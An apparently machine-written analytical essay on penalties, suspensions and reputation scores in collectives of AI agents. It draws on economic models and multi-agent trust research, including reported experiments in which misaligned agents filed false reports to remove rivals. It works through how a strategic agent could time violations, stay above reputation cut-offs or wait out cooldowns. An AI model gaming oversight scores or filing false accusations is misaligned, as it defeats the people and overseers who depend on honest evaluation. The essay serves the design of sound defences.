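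A fixed term can lead an agent to time a violation just before a quiet period, when influence is worth less. Suppose that the next five rounds contain only trivial decisions, in which influence is worth 0.2 per round instead of 1. An agent caught just before these rounds serves its whole five-round suspension during them. Its expected loss of influence from a violation falls from 2.15 to 0.43, so a prize of 1 becomes worth taking. An operator that knows when important decisions are due can do the same calculation for its agent.

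Many systems with escalating penalties count only recent violations, which can lead an agent to wait until its record is clean before it offends again. Suppose a first offence brings a five-round suspension and leaves a mark on the agent's record for 50 rounds after its return. Another offence in that time brings a 15-round suspension and a new mark. With prizes of 1 and 5 again, the expected loss from a violation is about 3.5 when the record is clean and at least 5.1 when it is marked, so a prize of 5 is worth taking only with a clean record. The agent takes large prizes until the collective catches it, serves its five rounds, complies for 50 rounds, and starts again as soon as the mark disappears.

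This is still far better than a flat five-round suspension. Large violations fall from 8 to 2.7 per 100 rounds, and the agent spends 7% of its time suspended instead of 20%. But anyone who studied only the 50 rounds after its return would wrongly conclude that the suspension had reformed it.

Consumer credit offers some evidence on what happens when a bad record expires. American law requires credit bureaus to remove personal bankruptcies from their reports after ten years. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market*, found that after the removal, people had substantially higher credit scores, more bank cards and higher limits. In the longer run, these people fell behind on payments more often than their scores based on the full record had predicted, so the old information was still useful and removing it did harm. The finding does not show that anyone waited for the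 date before borrowing recklessly, since people with more credit may get into difficulty without having planned to.

If a suspended agent can still gain 0.5 per round from misconduct, for example by misleading others in debate or passing confidential material to its operator, and faces no further penalty, the expected loss from a violation in the two-prize example falls from 2.65 to 1.77. No suspension, however long, then deters the agent from taking the large prize, because even a permanent one carries an expected loss of only 4.75. Rather than lengthen the term, the collective has to restrict what the agent can do while suspended or punish misconduct during the suspension separately.

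### Reputations that agents build and spend

In the two-prize model, the size of the prize does not depend on the agent's reputation. Economists have also studied markets where a seller with a better reputation gains more from cheating, because buyers buy more from a seller they trust. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) analyses a market where one seller stays while buyers come and go, and each new buyer sees only the seller's last few periods of conduct. Buyers think there is a small chance that the seller is committed to honest dealing, rather than an opportunist who cheats when cheating is profitable.

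An opportunistic seller behaves well until its last bad act drops out of the record. Buyers then cannot distinguish it from an honest seller and trust it most, so this is when cheating is most profitable. The seller cheats, the new bad act enters the record, and the seller has to rebuild its reputation.

Trust grows while the seller rebuilds its reputation, even though buyers can see the bad act and so know the seller is an opportunist. They can still trade with it at a profit because it has reason to behave during this period. The losses fall on later buyers who see a clean record. Liu and Skrzypacz call this a reputation bubble, by analogy with investors who knowingly buy an overpriced asset because they expect to sell before the price collapses.

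The same thing could happen in a collective that sets each agent's influence weight by its conduct over the last K rounds. An agent's weight, and so its gain from a violation, would be highest just when its visible record contained no warning for the others. The result is theoretical, and it depends on buyers reasoning correctly about the seller's plans and on what they can see. Bhaskar and Thomas (2018) point out in *Community Enforcement of Trust* that buyers in this market do not know how much the seller sold in the past, so they cannot work out what earlier buyers knew about the seller. A collective that stored past weights along with past conduct would give its members more information.

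A longer memory postpones the next opportunity to cheat, but a permanent one can undermine reputation. Bhaskar and Thomas cite work by Mehmet Ekmekci on a long-lived player whose actions others observe imperfectly. If the others have unlimited memory, they eventually learn what kind of player they face, and reputation stops mattering. Limiting their memory can preserve reputation's effect indefinitely. The dissertation *Essays on reputation and repeated games* finds that memory can also be too short. In its model, if records fade fast enough, the long-lived player always acts as though only the present mattered.

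### Random and hidden end dates

If agents exploit a known term, the collective can make its length random, but the term must then be longer on average to deter as well. Suppose that the collective restores a suspended agent with the same probability after each round. If the term averages 15 rounds, an agent loses only 4.19 from a violation at full compliance, so the gain of 5 is worth taking again. The random term has to average 22 rounds to deter as well as a fixed term of 15. This is because the agent discounts later rounds, so the rounds it gains from an early release matter more to it than the distant rounds it loses from a late one.

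Monnet and Quintin prove a general version of this result. Among all schedules that deter default equally well, full exclusion for a fixed number of periods keeps defaulters out for the shortest time on average, and so keeps the most borrowers active. It is also best, on average, for the defaulters themselves. Randomization helps in at most one period, and only because the ideal length of exclusion may not be a whole number of periods.

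Their market offers the same opportunities in every period, however, so nobody can time a violation to a quiet spell. Where quiet spells exist, a suspension of random length deters such timing better than a fixed one. Replacing a fixed term of five rounds with a random term that averages five reduces the expected loss of influence in normal times by only 8%, from 2.15 to 1.98. Just before the five-round quiet spell, it raises the expected loss from 0.43 to 0.80, because the suspension may continue into the busy period. That is still too little to deter a violation that gains 1, but it removes much of the advantage of planning around the agenda.

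Hiding the end date from the other agents solves a different problem, which is that they may end the sanction early. Bhaskar and Thomas study a large society in which borrowers and lenders meet once and never again. Each lender sees the borrower's record for the last K periods and cares only about whether this borrower will repay this loan. Suppose lenders are supposed to refuse credit to a defaulter for five periods. In the fifth, the defaulter is about to have a clean record and so has the same reason to repay as anyone else. A lender can profitably make the loan, which shortens the exclusion to four periods. The same argument then applies to the fourth period, and so on until there is no exclusion left, borrowers have no reason to repay, and lending collapses. This holds for every equilibrium that survives small random changes in the payoffs.

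The solution is to tell lenders only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last K periods, so that they cannot pick out borrowers who are about to regain a clean record. A recent defaulter still has most of the exclusion ahead and so loses little by defaulting again. Because lenders cannot tell who defaulted recently, this risk makes them wary of everyone with a bad record. The exclusion may have to last longer than is needed to deter borrowers from defaulting, because it must also deter lenders from making exceptions. If loans are very profitable, there is another equilibrium in which lenders sometimes lend to people with bad records. This keeps the exclusion short, but the resulting defaults can leave lenders with low profits.

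This problem arises when agents choose for themselves which colleagues to consult or believe. An agent that wants good advice today has no reason to ignore a capable colleague whose suspension ends tomorrow. Hiding the end date doesn't help with this problem if a program sets the weights in a central vote.

### Matching the penalty to the prize

A collective could set a different term for each kind of violation. In the two-prize example, three rounds are enough to deter the small prize and 15 to deter the large one. Separate terms deter no more than a uniform 15 rounds, but an agent wrongly accused of a small violation loses influence for three rounds instead of 15.

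The collective still has to estimate how much the agent would gain from a violation. If the agent can make a violation worth 5 look like a small one, its expected loss from the penalty is 1.35, which doesn't deter the agent.

Another option is to count only important decisions towards the suspension. In the quiet-spell example, an agent suspended just before the spell would have no influence during it and would then serve its five rounds in the busy period. Its expected loss would be 2.09, almost the same as in normal times. In the two-prize example, a suspension lasting until two high-prize decisions had passed would deter violations for either prize. It would last 20 rounds on average, compared with 15 for a fixed term, because its length again depends on chance.

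This remedy requires someone to choose which decisions count as important, and if that list is published in advance, every agent can predict when large prizes will be available. It also excludes the offender from the decisions where its skill may be most useful. The longer the agent expects to wait for an important decision, the more it discounts the loss, so a collective that rarely makes important decisions would need another penalty as well.

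### Making return depend on conduct

The collective could also refuse to restore an agent until it has behaved well for a certain number of rounds. This adds little to a fixed term, because an agent whose vote has no weight gains nothing by misusing it, so it can easily comply and return on the earliest date. If it has to complete 15 clean rounds, it loses its influence for as long as it would under a fixed suspension of 15 rounds.

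The condition matters more for agents that make honest mistakes. Suppose the collective wrongly records a violation in 5% of an agent's rounds, and each false record resets the count. The agent then needs 23 rounds on average to complete 15 clean ones in a row. A well-behaved agent may therefore stay suspended longer than one that plans to offend again but makes fewer mistakes in the meantime.

Good conduct during a probation is better evidence if the agent could gain by misbehaving, so it needs part of its weight back during that time. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies a similar arrangement. Two players follow a sequence of moves and start again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. In the main example, each player gets 3 per round from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection,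 while a lone defector gets 5. If the sequence began with cooperation, a player could cheat, start again and cheat once more. The sequence therefore has to begin with a low-payoff "hazing period" of mutual defection, which a player who cheats must repeat.

Cheating raises a player's payoff by 2, and each round of hazing lowers it by 2 compared with cooperation. One round only cancels the gain, so deterring very patient players takes at least two. Russell and colleagues model a population in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. Cooperation can spread, but the population tends to settle on a longer hazing period than necessary because more starting points lead there. Their agents copy successful strategies and do not plan ahead, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that looks for the best time to cheat.

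A probation of this kind is still a fixed penalty. If the gain from cheating were 10 in some rounds, two rounds of probation would not deter cheating in those rounds. Every new relationship also starts with probation, so agents that have done nothing wrong must go through it too. In a collective, newcomers would have as little influence as returning offenders.

### Making the prize smaller

The remaining remedy keeps the suspension the same length and gives each agent less influence over high-prize decisions. Suppose both the prize and the value of influence in those rounds fall in proportion to the agent's weight. At half weight, the prize of 5 becomes 2.5, which is still worth taking under a five-round suspension. At 40% weight, it becomes 2, and a five-round suspension is enough to make the agent comply in every round. Without the reduction, that would take a 15-round suspension.

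If every agent's weight is multiplied by 0.4, the remaining 60% has to go to additional agents, human reviewers or some other new voters, because otherwise each agent keeps the same share of the vote. The new voters must be independent of the first group, since extra copies of the same model might all pursue the same prize. On a small panel, a cut in weight may leave an agent's voting power unchanged, and then the prize stays at 5. Even when the cut works, the collective relies less on a good agent in the decisions where good judgment matters most.

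If the collective can tell which decisions carry large prizes, it can instead check those decisions more carefully. If it detects every violation in the high-prize rounds, a six-round suspension deters violations for the prize of 5 without reducing anyone's weight. This requires a full audit of one decision in ten, and the agent must not be able to move its violations to decisions that the collective has wrongly classed as unimportant.

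## Do reputation scores that recover reward agents that alternate good and bad conduct?

Many collectives never set a term for a suspension. They keep a reputation score for each agent, update it after every round and let the agent's influence weight follow it. Misconduct lowers the score and later good conduct raises it, so an agent can lose influence and regain it without anyone having chosen T. A common rule for the update is

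s′ = λs + (1−λ)x

Here s is the old score and s′ is the new one. The value x is 1 if the agent behaved well in the latest round and 0 if the collective caught it in a violation. The forgetting factor, λ, is the share of the old score that carries over. With λ = 0.9, the latest round makes up a tenth of the new score, and its effect shrinks by a tenth each round after that.

Suppose an agent has full weight while its score is at least 0.7 and no weight below that. An agent whose score has fallen to 0 needs 12 good rounds to regain its weight, while one with a score of 0.656 needs only two. The rule therefore suspends agents, but the length of the suspension depends on how far the score has fallen and how the agent behaves in the meantime.

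### Staying above the cut-off

An agent with a perfect record has a score of 1. A first violation lowers it to 0.9, a second to 0.81 and a third to 0.729. A fourth would lower it to 0.656, which is below the cut-off for keeping its weight, so the agent stops at three. Three good rounds then raise the score to 0.802, and another violation lowers it to 0.722. The agent can repeat this pattern of three good rounds and one bad one forever, because its score after each violation falls towards 0.709 but never reaches the cut-off.

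The agent thus commits violations in a quarter of all rounds while holding full weight, even though the collective detects every one. If it left only two good rounds between violations, its score would eventually fall below 0.7. If the collective detects only half of the violations, the agent can commit roughly twice as many.

An agent that waits for large prizes does even better. If a prize of 5 comes up every tenth round, the agent can take each one, behave well in between, and keep its score above 0.84. A five-round suspension would also end before the next prize, but it would remove the agent's influence in half of all rounds.

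Changing λ does not solve the problem.

| Forgetting factor (λ) | Violations in a row, from a perfect record, without losing weight | Good rounds needed to return from a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 35 | 120 |

With a low λ, an agent's reputation drops quickly after the first violation but recovers almost at once. With a high λ, a ruined reputation is slow to rebuild, but an agent with a good reputation can misbehave for a long time before losing it. Because λ sets the speed of both the fall and the recovery, the designer cannot combine a fast fall with a slow recovery.

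Separate rates for lowering and raising the score can provide both. The reputation system MiniRep, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps a record of each agent's recent quality. A new answer counts for 30% of the updated record if it is worse than the existing record and 8% if it is better. If the score in the example followed these rates, one violation would lower it from 1 to 0.7, and the agent would need 14 good rounds to get back to 0.9. If an agent kept repeating three good rounds and one bad one, its score would settle between 0.34 and 0.49, and it would have no weight.

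Some collectives have no cut-off and make an agent's weight proportional to its score, which deters very little. With λ = 0.9, one violation lowers the weight by 0.1 in the next round, then by 0.09, 0.081, and so on. These losses add up to exactly 1, so the agent loses the equivalent of one round of full influence. The sum is the same for every λ, because a lower λ makes the first loss larger but the later losses shrink faster. At a discount factor of 0.95, the total loss is worth 0.66v when λ is 0.9 and 0.90v when λ is 0.5. Even with perfect detection, such a score never deters a violation whose prize is larger than v, whereas a four-round suspension deters one with a prize of 3v.

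### Early defences against the on-off attack

Security researchers call this alternation of good and bad conduct an on-off attack. In 2005, Mudhakar Srivatsa, Li Xiong and Ling Liu proposed TrustGuard, a defence for peer-to-peer networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it updates scores like a PID controller, a device that keeps a machine at a steady temperature or speed by responding to the current value, the accumulated past and the rate of change. A sudden fall in an agent's conduct therefore lowers its score more than it would under a plain average.

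Another defence changes how strongly users of the scores prefer high-scoring peers. In *ReDS*, Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2018) studied networks in which computers pass on one another's searches and a malicious computer can return a false result. Each computer scores its peers by the fading rule and uses the scores to choose where to send its next search. They analysed a choice between one attacker and one honest peer whose score stays fixed. The attacker misbehaves while its chance of being chosen is high enough and behaves well otherwise.

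The outcome depended on the forgetting factor and the strength of the preference. With slow forgetting (λ = 0.99) and a weak preference, the attacker's score fell to about 0.42 in the case that suited it best, and it still received about a third of the searches. With slow forgetting and a very strong preference, an attacker that used separate thresholds for starting and stopping could corrupt at most 7.1% of searches, and only by behaving honestly most of the time. With fast forgetting (λ = 0.5) and a very strong preference, it managed a single attack. Its score then fell below the honest peer's, so nobody chose it again and it could not rebuild its record.

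That last result amounts to permanent exclusion for one offence. An honest peer that failed once would also be excluded permanently, but the analysis could not show this because it held the honest peer's score constant.

Akavipat and colleagues also simulated a network of 1,000 computers, a fifth of them malicious, in which each attacker corrupted a fixed share of searches. The attackers did the most damage when they corrupted about 60% of them, which made 2.1% of all searches fail. When they corrupted every search, the scores exposed them sooner and the failure rate was about 1.5%. The scores kept the damage small in both cases.

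An attacker can also vary its conduct by peer instead of by round. In a further simulation, peers shared their scores, and the attacker cheated only the peer that used it most, which sent it half of its searches. This peer still gave the attacker a good score in 98.6% of cases, because the others truthfully reported good service. A collective of AI agents faces a similar risk if its scores weight every decision equally, since an agent can build a good reputation on many easy questions and then behave badly on a few that matter.

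Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing*, tested a "circuit-breaker" for networks of devices that rate the customers they work for. In their simulation, a dishonest device behaved well for five tasks, reached a trust value of 0.82 and then submitted a false rating. Its trust collapsed, but without the circuit-breaker it recovered to 0.80 within four more tasks. The circuit-breaker resets a device's trust to the starting value of 0.01 whenever it falls by more than 0.5 between two tasks, and slows the recovery. An attacker whose ratings are only moderately false would never trigger the reset, because each fall in trust would be too small.

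Every fading score depends on a guess about how quickly old evidence goes out of date. Lygizou and Kalles (2025) point out in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* that agents change at different speeds and times, so forgetting at a fixed rate works badly. An agent may change because of a fault, a shortage of resources or an attack, and the same λ has to be used for all three.

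### False reports by misaligned agents

The reports that feed a score can be false, as they often were in the simulations of Ye and Steinhardt. Their three competitive environments each ran for 15 rounds:

- In the social-media environment, agents advertise products, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer.
- In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose between them.
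- In the fishing environment, agents harvest from a shared lake, where overfishing can wipe out the stock for everyone.

The agents had to follow rules that Ye and Steinhardt adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards and the United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. Half of the agents in each run were well behaved, and the other half had either received the harmful training on unrelated material or been told to be ruthless. The instructions to be ruthless came in three strengths, from winning at all costs to openly using reports as a weapon. Ye and Steinhardt tested the four kinds of bad agent in three environments and ran each of the 12 combinations eight times.

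The agents with harmful training made their false accusations in the social-media and chatbot environments. In the fishing environment, most of their reports were accurate. Self-interest may explain the difference, since removing any competitor helps an advertiser or a chatbot, but a fishing agent gains most from removing those that take too many fish. Some of the agents with harmful training wrote in their reasoning that they would use reports to eliminate competitors, and none of the well-behaved agents did.

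By contrast, agents told only to win at all costs filed false reports freely in the fishing environment too. There, the rule that removed any reported agent removed most agents within three rounds.

### Three ways to count a false report

A small language model can check each report before the collective acts on it, but each check has a price, and a reporter whose claim fails can simply try again. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave every agent a reporting weight that depends on its record. Let u be the number of its reports that the checker upheld and f the number it rejected. Under the first version, RepVote, the weight is

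r = (2 + u) / (3 + u + f)

A new agent starts with a weight of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's weight to the accused agent's suspicion score, and the checker examines the case when this score reaches 2/3. If the checker finds the accusation true, the accused agent leaves permanently. So a new agent can trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record needs others to make the same accusation.

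RepVote counts upheld and rejected reports equally, so an agent can make up for false reports with true ones. If it files two true reports for each false one, its weight stays at about 2/3 and it can keep triggering checks alone. For example, its weight is 22/33 after 20 true and 10 false reports. Other agents' violations give it true reports to file, so it can offset its false ones with little effort.

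The obvious remedy is to count each false report k times:

r = (2 + u) / (3 + u + kf)

With k = 3, an agent needs six true reports for each false one to keep its starting weight. But the penalty levels off. If an agent files one true report for each false one, each pair adds 1 to the numerator and 4 to the denominator, so its weight approaches 1/4. Once its weight is close to 1/4, further false reports barely lower it as long as the agent keeps filing true ones.

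EscRepVote removes this plateau through escalation. The first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on:

r = (2 + u) / (3 + u + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

True reports now add to an agent's weight at a steady rate while the penalties grow faster and faster, so the weight of any agent that keeps filing false reports falls towards zero. The table shows the weight of a half-honest reporter under each rule, with k = 3 for the last two rules.

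| Reports filed, half of them false | Equal counting (RepVote) | Each false report counts three times | Escalating (EscRepVote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Escalating penalties limit abuse but do not end it. If an agent files 300 reports, with all the true ones first, 100 can be false under RepVote without its weight ever falling below the starting level. The limit is 42 under the fixed threefold penalty and nine under EscRepVote. An agent with a good record could therefore file these nine false reports when removing a rival would benefit it most. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis assumes that an agent always lies at the same rate, and they note that it does not cover agents that adapt to their current reputation.

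### Results in the 12 settings

The experiments compared five rules: removal after any report, removal after a check, a rule called Backfire that also removed any agent whose report failed the check, RepVote and EscRepVote. Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each rule removed agents that had broken the rules while keeping those that had not. On their scale, random removal scores 1 and higher is better. These are the scores against agents with harmful training:

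| Rule | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and beat RepVote in 10. Backfire did best in five settings, all with agents that had hints or orders to abuse the reports, because false reports there reliably identified bad agents. It did worse than chance in the chatbot environment with harmful training because it also removed honest agents that made a mistake. EscRepVote avoids this because a rejected report lowers the reporter's influence but never removes the reporter.

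The differences between single settings are partly noise. EscRepVote scored well below RepVote in the fishing environment, but this may not mean that escalation was too harsh on agents whose reports were mostly true, since an even harsher version with k = 5 scored 8.93 there in a smaller test with four runs per setting. In that test, k = 3 was the best choice in six of the nine settings, and k = 1 in none.

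The scores measure how well a rule sorts agents, which is closer to containment than to deterrence. The loss of reporting weight also has no fixed term, since only later true reports can reverse it. Ye and Steinhardt did not test suspensions of any length. They list temporary suspension as an open question and expect it to do less damage when a report is wrong but to deter violations less.

### A cooldown combined with a check of the current answer

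Both the fading score and EscRepVote respond only after a violation, so an agent with an excellent record can use its full weight for one harmful answer. MiniRep, the system by Zhang and colleagues, also evaluates the current answer before it counts the votes. It estimates each answer's quality from its agreement with the other answers and from a small language model's assessment. A second, even smaller model checks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees. If the combined evidence is strong enough, MiniRep flags the answer and cuts its weight to almost nothing, however good the agent's record. Agents therefore have less to gain from building a good reputation and then misusing it.

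A flag also starts a cooldown of three tasks, during which the agent has at most a fiftieth of its normal weight and MiniRep considers it for the panel only after unrestricted agents. Separate records of suspicion reduce its weight for longer. These fade a little with each valid answer, and faster once the agent has given three good answers in a row. A good answer raises no flag and is not much worse than the median. A poor answer resets the count of consecutive good answers to zero. An unreadable answer leaves the count and the records unchanged but still shortens the cooldown by one task, so an agent can wait out the cooldown without doing any useful work.

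The cooldown is only slightly longer for habitual offenders than for first-time ones. Under Zhang and colleagues' formulas, an agent flagged once faces the heavy restriction for three tasks. An agent flagged many times in a row faces it for about four tasks after the last flag, provided that it then answers well, although its long-term quality record will be worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep against attackers that build a reputation first. In each run, three of the ten agents were attackers that behaved honestly for the first 30 tasks. Under the attack the paper calls OnOff, all three then submitted corrupted answers to each of the remaining 70 tasks. Under a second attack, Adapt, only some of them did so on any one task. Zhang and colleagues combined these two attacks with four ways of choosing the malicious agents, which gave eight conditions, and ran them on a set of programming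 problems.

MiniRep solved more problems than the best of seven rival methods in five conditions, tied in two and lost in one. It did better in all four OnOff conditions, solving 81% or 82% of problems compared with 78% to 81% for the best rival. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so the margins are one to three problems. Equal voting solved only 45% to 48%, so records of past conduct clearly helped, but older reputation methods provided most of that benefit.

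In these tests, OnOff attackers build a reputation through good conduct once and then, despite the attack's name, never return to good conduct. The results therefore do not show how MiniRep copes with agents that serve a cooldown, behave well and attack again. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the system without its cooldown. On the programming problems, the detector that triggers the cooldown caught only about 9% of corrupted answers, averaged over five kinds of attack. At that rate, an agent that attacked on every task would be in cooldown about a quarter of the time.

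A detection rate this low would also make the cooldown a weak deterrent. With p = 0.09 and δ = 0.95, the expected loss from three rounds without influence is about a quarter of v. The attackers in the experiment followed a script, so they would have continued regardless of the penalty.

### Flagged agents that fade back into use

A score can also recover when an agent does nothing. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents look up ratings of tools and other agents before using them and leave their own ratings afterwards. An agent without ratings has a score of 0.5. Each rating loses half its influence every three days, so without new ratings any score drifts back towards 0.5.

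Under Cairn's formula, an agent with 20 fresh ratings of zero has a score of 0.10. If nobody uses the agent for 12 days, its score rises to 0.44, close to that of a newcomer. The agent only has to wait for its score to improve, whereas the fading rule at the start of this section requires good conduct.

Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave correct answers for a while and then only wrong ones. Other agents chose whom to consult with a probability proportional to reputation scores. The system identified 95% of the switching agents within the simulated period, and they then received few requests. As their bad ratings faded, other agents consulted them again, they gave more wrong answers, and the system flagged them again. The fading of ratings was enough to produce this cycle, since the switching agents followed a fixed script and did not plan their returns. An agent that understood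 how ratings fade could plan its misconduct accordingly, like the sellers in the economic models of reputation cycles.

A stricter rule made detection worse. When agents consulted only peers with a score of at least 0.5 and enough ratings to support it, low-rated agents received no requests and so no new ratings. Detection fell to 0.07 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 when low-rated agents still received occasional requests. A collective that votes can avoid this trade-off by continuing to check a suspended agent's answers without counting them.

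### Escalation and agents that have been repaired

Escalation treats an agent's tenth offence as proof of a lasting disposition. This is reasonable if the agent stays the same, but an operator can retrain a faulty agent, correct its instructions or replace the model behind it. The old record then no longer describes the current agent. The table shows how many upheld reports an agent needs to regain its starting weight under Ye and Steinhardt's three rules, again with k = 3.

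| False reports on record | Equal counting | Each counts three times | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files one true report per round would need 330 rounds to recover from ten false ones. Until then, the collective gets little benefit from a repaired agent's reports, and the operator has little reason to repair it.

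When penalties escalate and past rejections never expire, honest agents also lose influence. If the checker rejects 5% of a careful agent's reports, through its own errors or the agent's, the agent's weight settles at about 0.86 under the fixed threefold penalty. Under EscRepVote, it falls below the starting weight of 2/3 after a little over 100 reports and keeps falling. EscRepVote responds to the number of rejected reports more than to their share, so every active reporter ends up with almost no weight if the collective runs for long enough, though experiments of 15 rounds are too short to show this.

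Very quick forgiveness has the opposite fault. Lygizou and Kalles describe a scheme for energy trading in which an agent that refused to cooperate can regain trust by cooperating three times in a row. A repaired agent passes this test easily, but so does one waiting for its next opportunity to cheat. For the second agent, the scheme is a three-round suspension. At δ = 0.95, this deters violations worth up to 2.7v if the collective catches every violation.

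A compromise is to escalate the penalty but count only each agent's last 100 reports. The careful agent with 5% of its reports rejected would then stay close to its starting weight, while one with 10% rejected would fall to 0.36. A repaired agent would have a clean record within 100 reports, whatever it had done before. An agent that planned ahead could still file about five false reports in every hundred, compared with about 14 under the fixed threefold penalty and 33 under equal counting.

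The collective could also restore an agent's weight as soon as the operator shows that it has repaired the agent. If this also erased the agent's record, operators would have a reason to claim a repair after every offence, which would have much the same effect as whitewashing. The collective can reduce this incentive by cancelling the old penalties but keeping the count of offences. An agent with ten false reports would return with a weight of 2/3, but its eleventh would count 33 times and cut its weight to 0.06. A newcomer's weight would drop only to 0.33 after a first false report. A successful repair would thus keep its full value, while a false claim of repair would be useful only once. However, a single mistake by the checker could then remove almost all the influence of an agent that had behaved perfectly since its return.

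## What does the penalty cost when the agent is innocent or useful?

Any collective that acts on imperfect evidence will sometimes suspend an agent that did nothing wrong. Economists met this problem when studying cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price drops if a firm overproduces, but it also drops if demand is weak.

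The firms agree on a trigger price, and each produces its restricted share while the market price stays at or above it. If the price falls below the trigger, all the firms compete normally for a fixed number of periods, then return to restricted output regardless of the price in the meantime. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely, and the agreement holds if the added risk outweighs the added profit.

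In equilibrium, no firm ever overproduces, so every price war that breaks out is the result of weak demand. The firms know this, because each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat. They go through with the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and they would all start doing it.

If suspension deters every violation in a collective, every agent it suspends is innocent. A designer who reviewed the cases and found no guilty agent might abolish the penalty as useless, and violations would then begin. Even when some agents misbehave, most suspensions can be mistaken. If agents commit violations in 1% of rounds, and the collective flags half of these violations and 2% of honest rounds, about four in five flags are mistaken.

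A cartel has to punish all its members because it cannot tell who caused a low price. A collective can usually trace a bad vote to one agent and suspend only that one. But if it knows only that someone leaked a document, it has the same problem as the cartel.

### How much time an honest agent loses

Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. On average, 40 weeks of cooperation precede each war, so the firms spend a fifth of their time in price wars. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

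The same calculation applies to an honest agent. Suppose the collective wrongly flags it in 2% of its active rounds and suspends it for ten rounds each time. On average, it works for 50 rounds and is then suspended for ten, so it spends one sixth of its time suspended. In general, if f is the rate of false flags per active round and T is the number of rounds each suspension lasts, the agent spends a share fT/(1+fT) of its time suspended.

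Time limits on punishment matter more when the evidence is less reliable. If an honest agent is falsely flagged in 5% of rounds, ten-round suspensions exclude it for a third of the time, while permanent removal excludes it for good after 20 rounds on average. Even with a 2% false-flag rate, a panel of nine honest agents that uses permanent removal loses its first member after about six rounds and has about three left after 50.

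False flags also weaken deterrence. A violation raises the chance of a suspension from f to p, not from zero to p, and good standing is worth less to an agent that expects to lose it by accident. Compliance then pays when

g ≤ (p−f)·δ(1−δ^T)·V, where V = v / (1−δ+fδ(1−δ^T))

V is the value of good standing to an agent that always complies. Green and Porter derive an expression of the same form for the extra profit from colluding. The table uses a prize of 3 and the earlier values δ = 0.95, p = 0.5 and v = 1.

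| False flags per active round | Shortest suspension that deters | Share of an honest agent's time suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 rounds | 0% |
| 1% | 9 rounds | 8% |
| 2% | 10 rounds | 17% |
| 5% | 15 rounds | 43% |
| 10% | none is long enough | – |

When the evidence is worse, suspensions must be longer, and they also fall on innocent agents more often. At 10%, behaving honestly protects an agent so little that even permanent removal fails to deter misconduct.

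A collective can also demand less of its agents. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, worked out the best trigger and punishment length for a cartel and found that the firms should produce more than the amount that maximises their joint profit in a single period. They accept lower profits in normal times so that price wars are rarer and shorter. When demand is noisier, the firms should restrain output by the same amount or less. A collective could similarly tolerate minor breaches that it cannot reliably tell from honest mistakes.

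### What the collective loses

A suspended agent also stops contributing to the joint answer. Suppose nine agents vote on questions with two possible answers, each agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 90.1% of the time, or 87.4% if the collective suspends two agents. On a smaller panel, the loss is greater, and a suspension may also let one agent decide every vote, as in the panel with weights 4, 3 and 2.

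Real models make many of the same mistakes, so suspending one reduces a panel's accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models averaged about 68% accuracy. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, but the models' majority vote reached 72.0%, barely above the best single model's 71.8%.

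Kohli calculates a panel's number of effective votes as k/(1+(k−1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Seven are equivalent to 2.09, so suspending two typical judges reduces the panel's effective votes by less than a tenth of a vote.

Suspending an agent lowers a group's accuracy very little when its members tend to make the same errors, and copies of a single model are the extreme case. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve items such as factual claims and computer programs. They estimated the correlation between the hidden tendencies behind two agents' errors. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated samples from one model, and taking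 a majority of three samples barely improved decisions. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for models from different families. In Li and Hai's mathematical model, nine agents with that correlation and 70% individual accuracy reach only about 74.0% accuracy together, and suspending two lowers this to 73.7%.

Agents that share a model can still differ if they see different material. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers at council meetings, using the same model with different examples or context. It reports that between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and that the majority vote outperformed all three.

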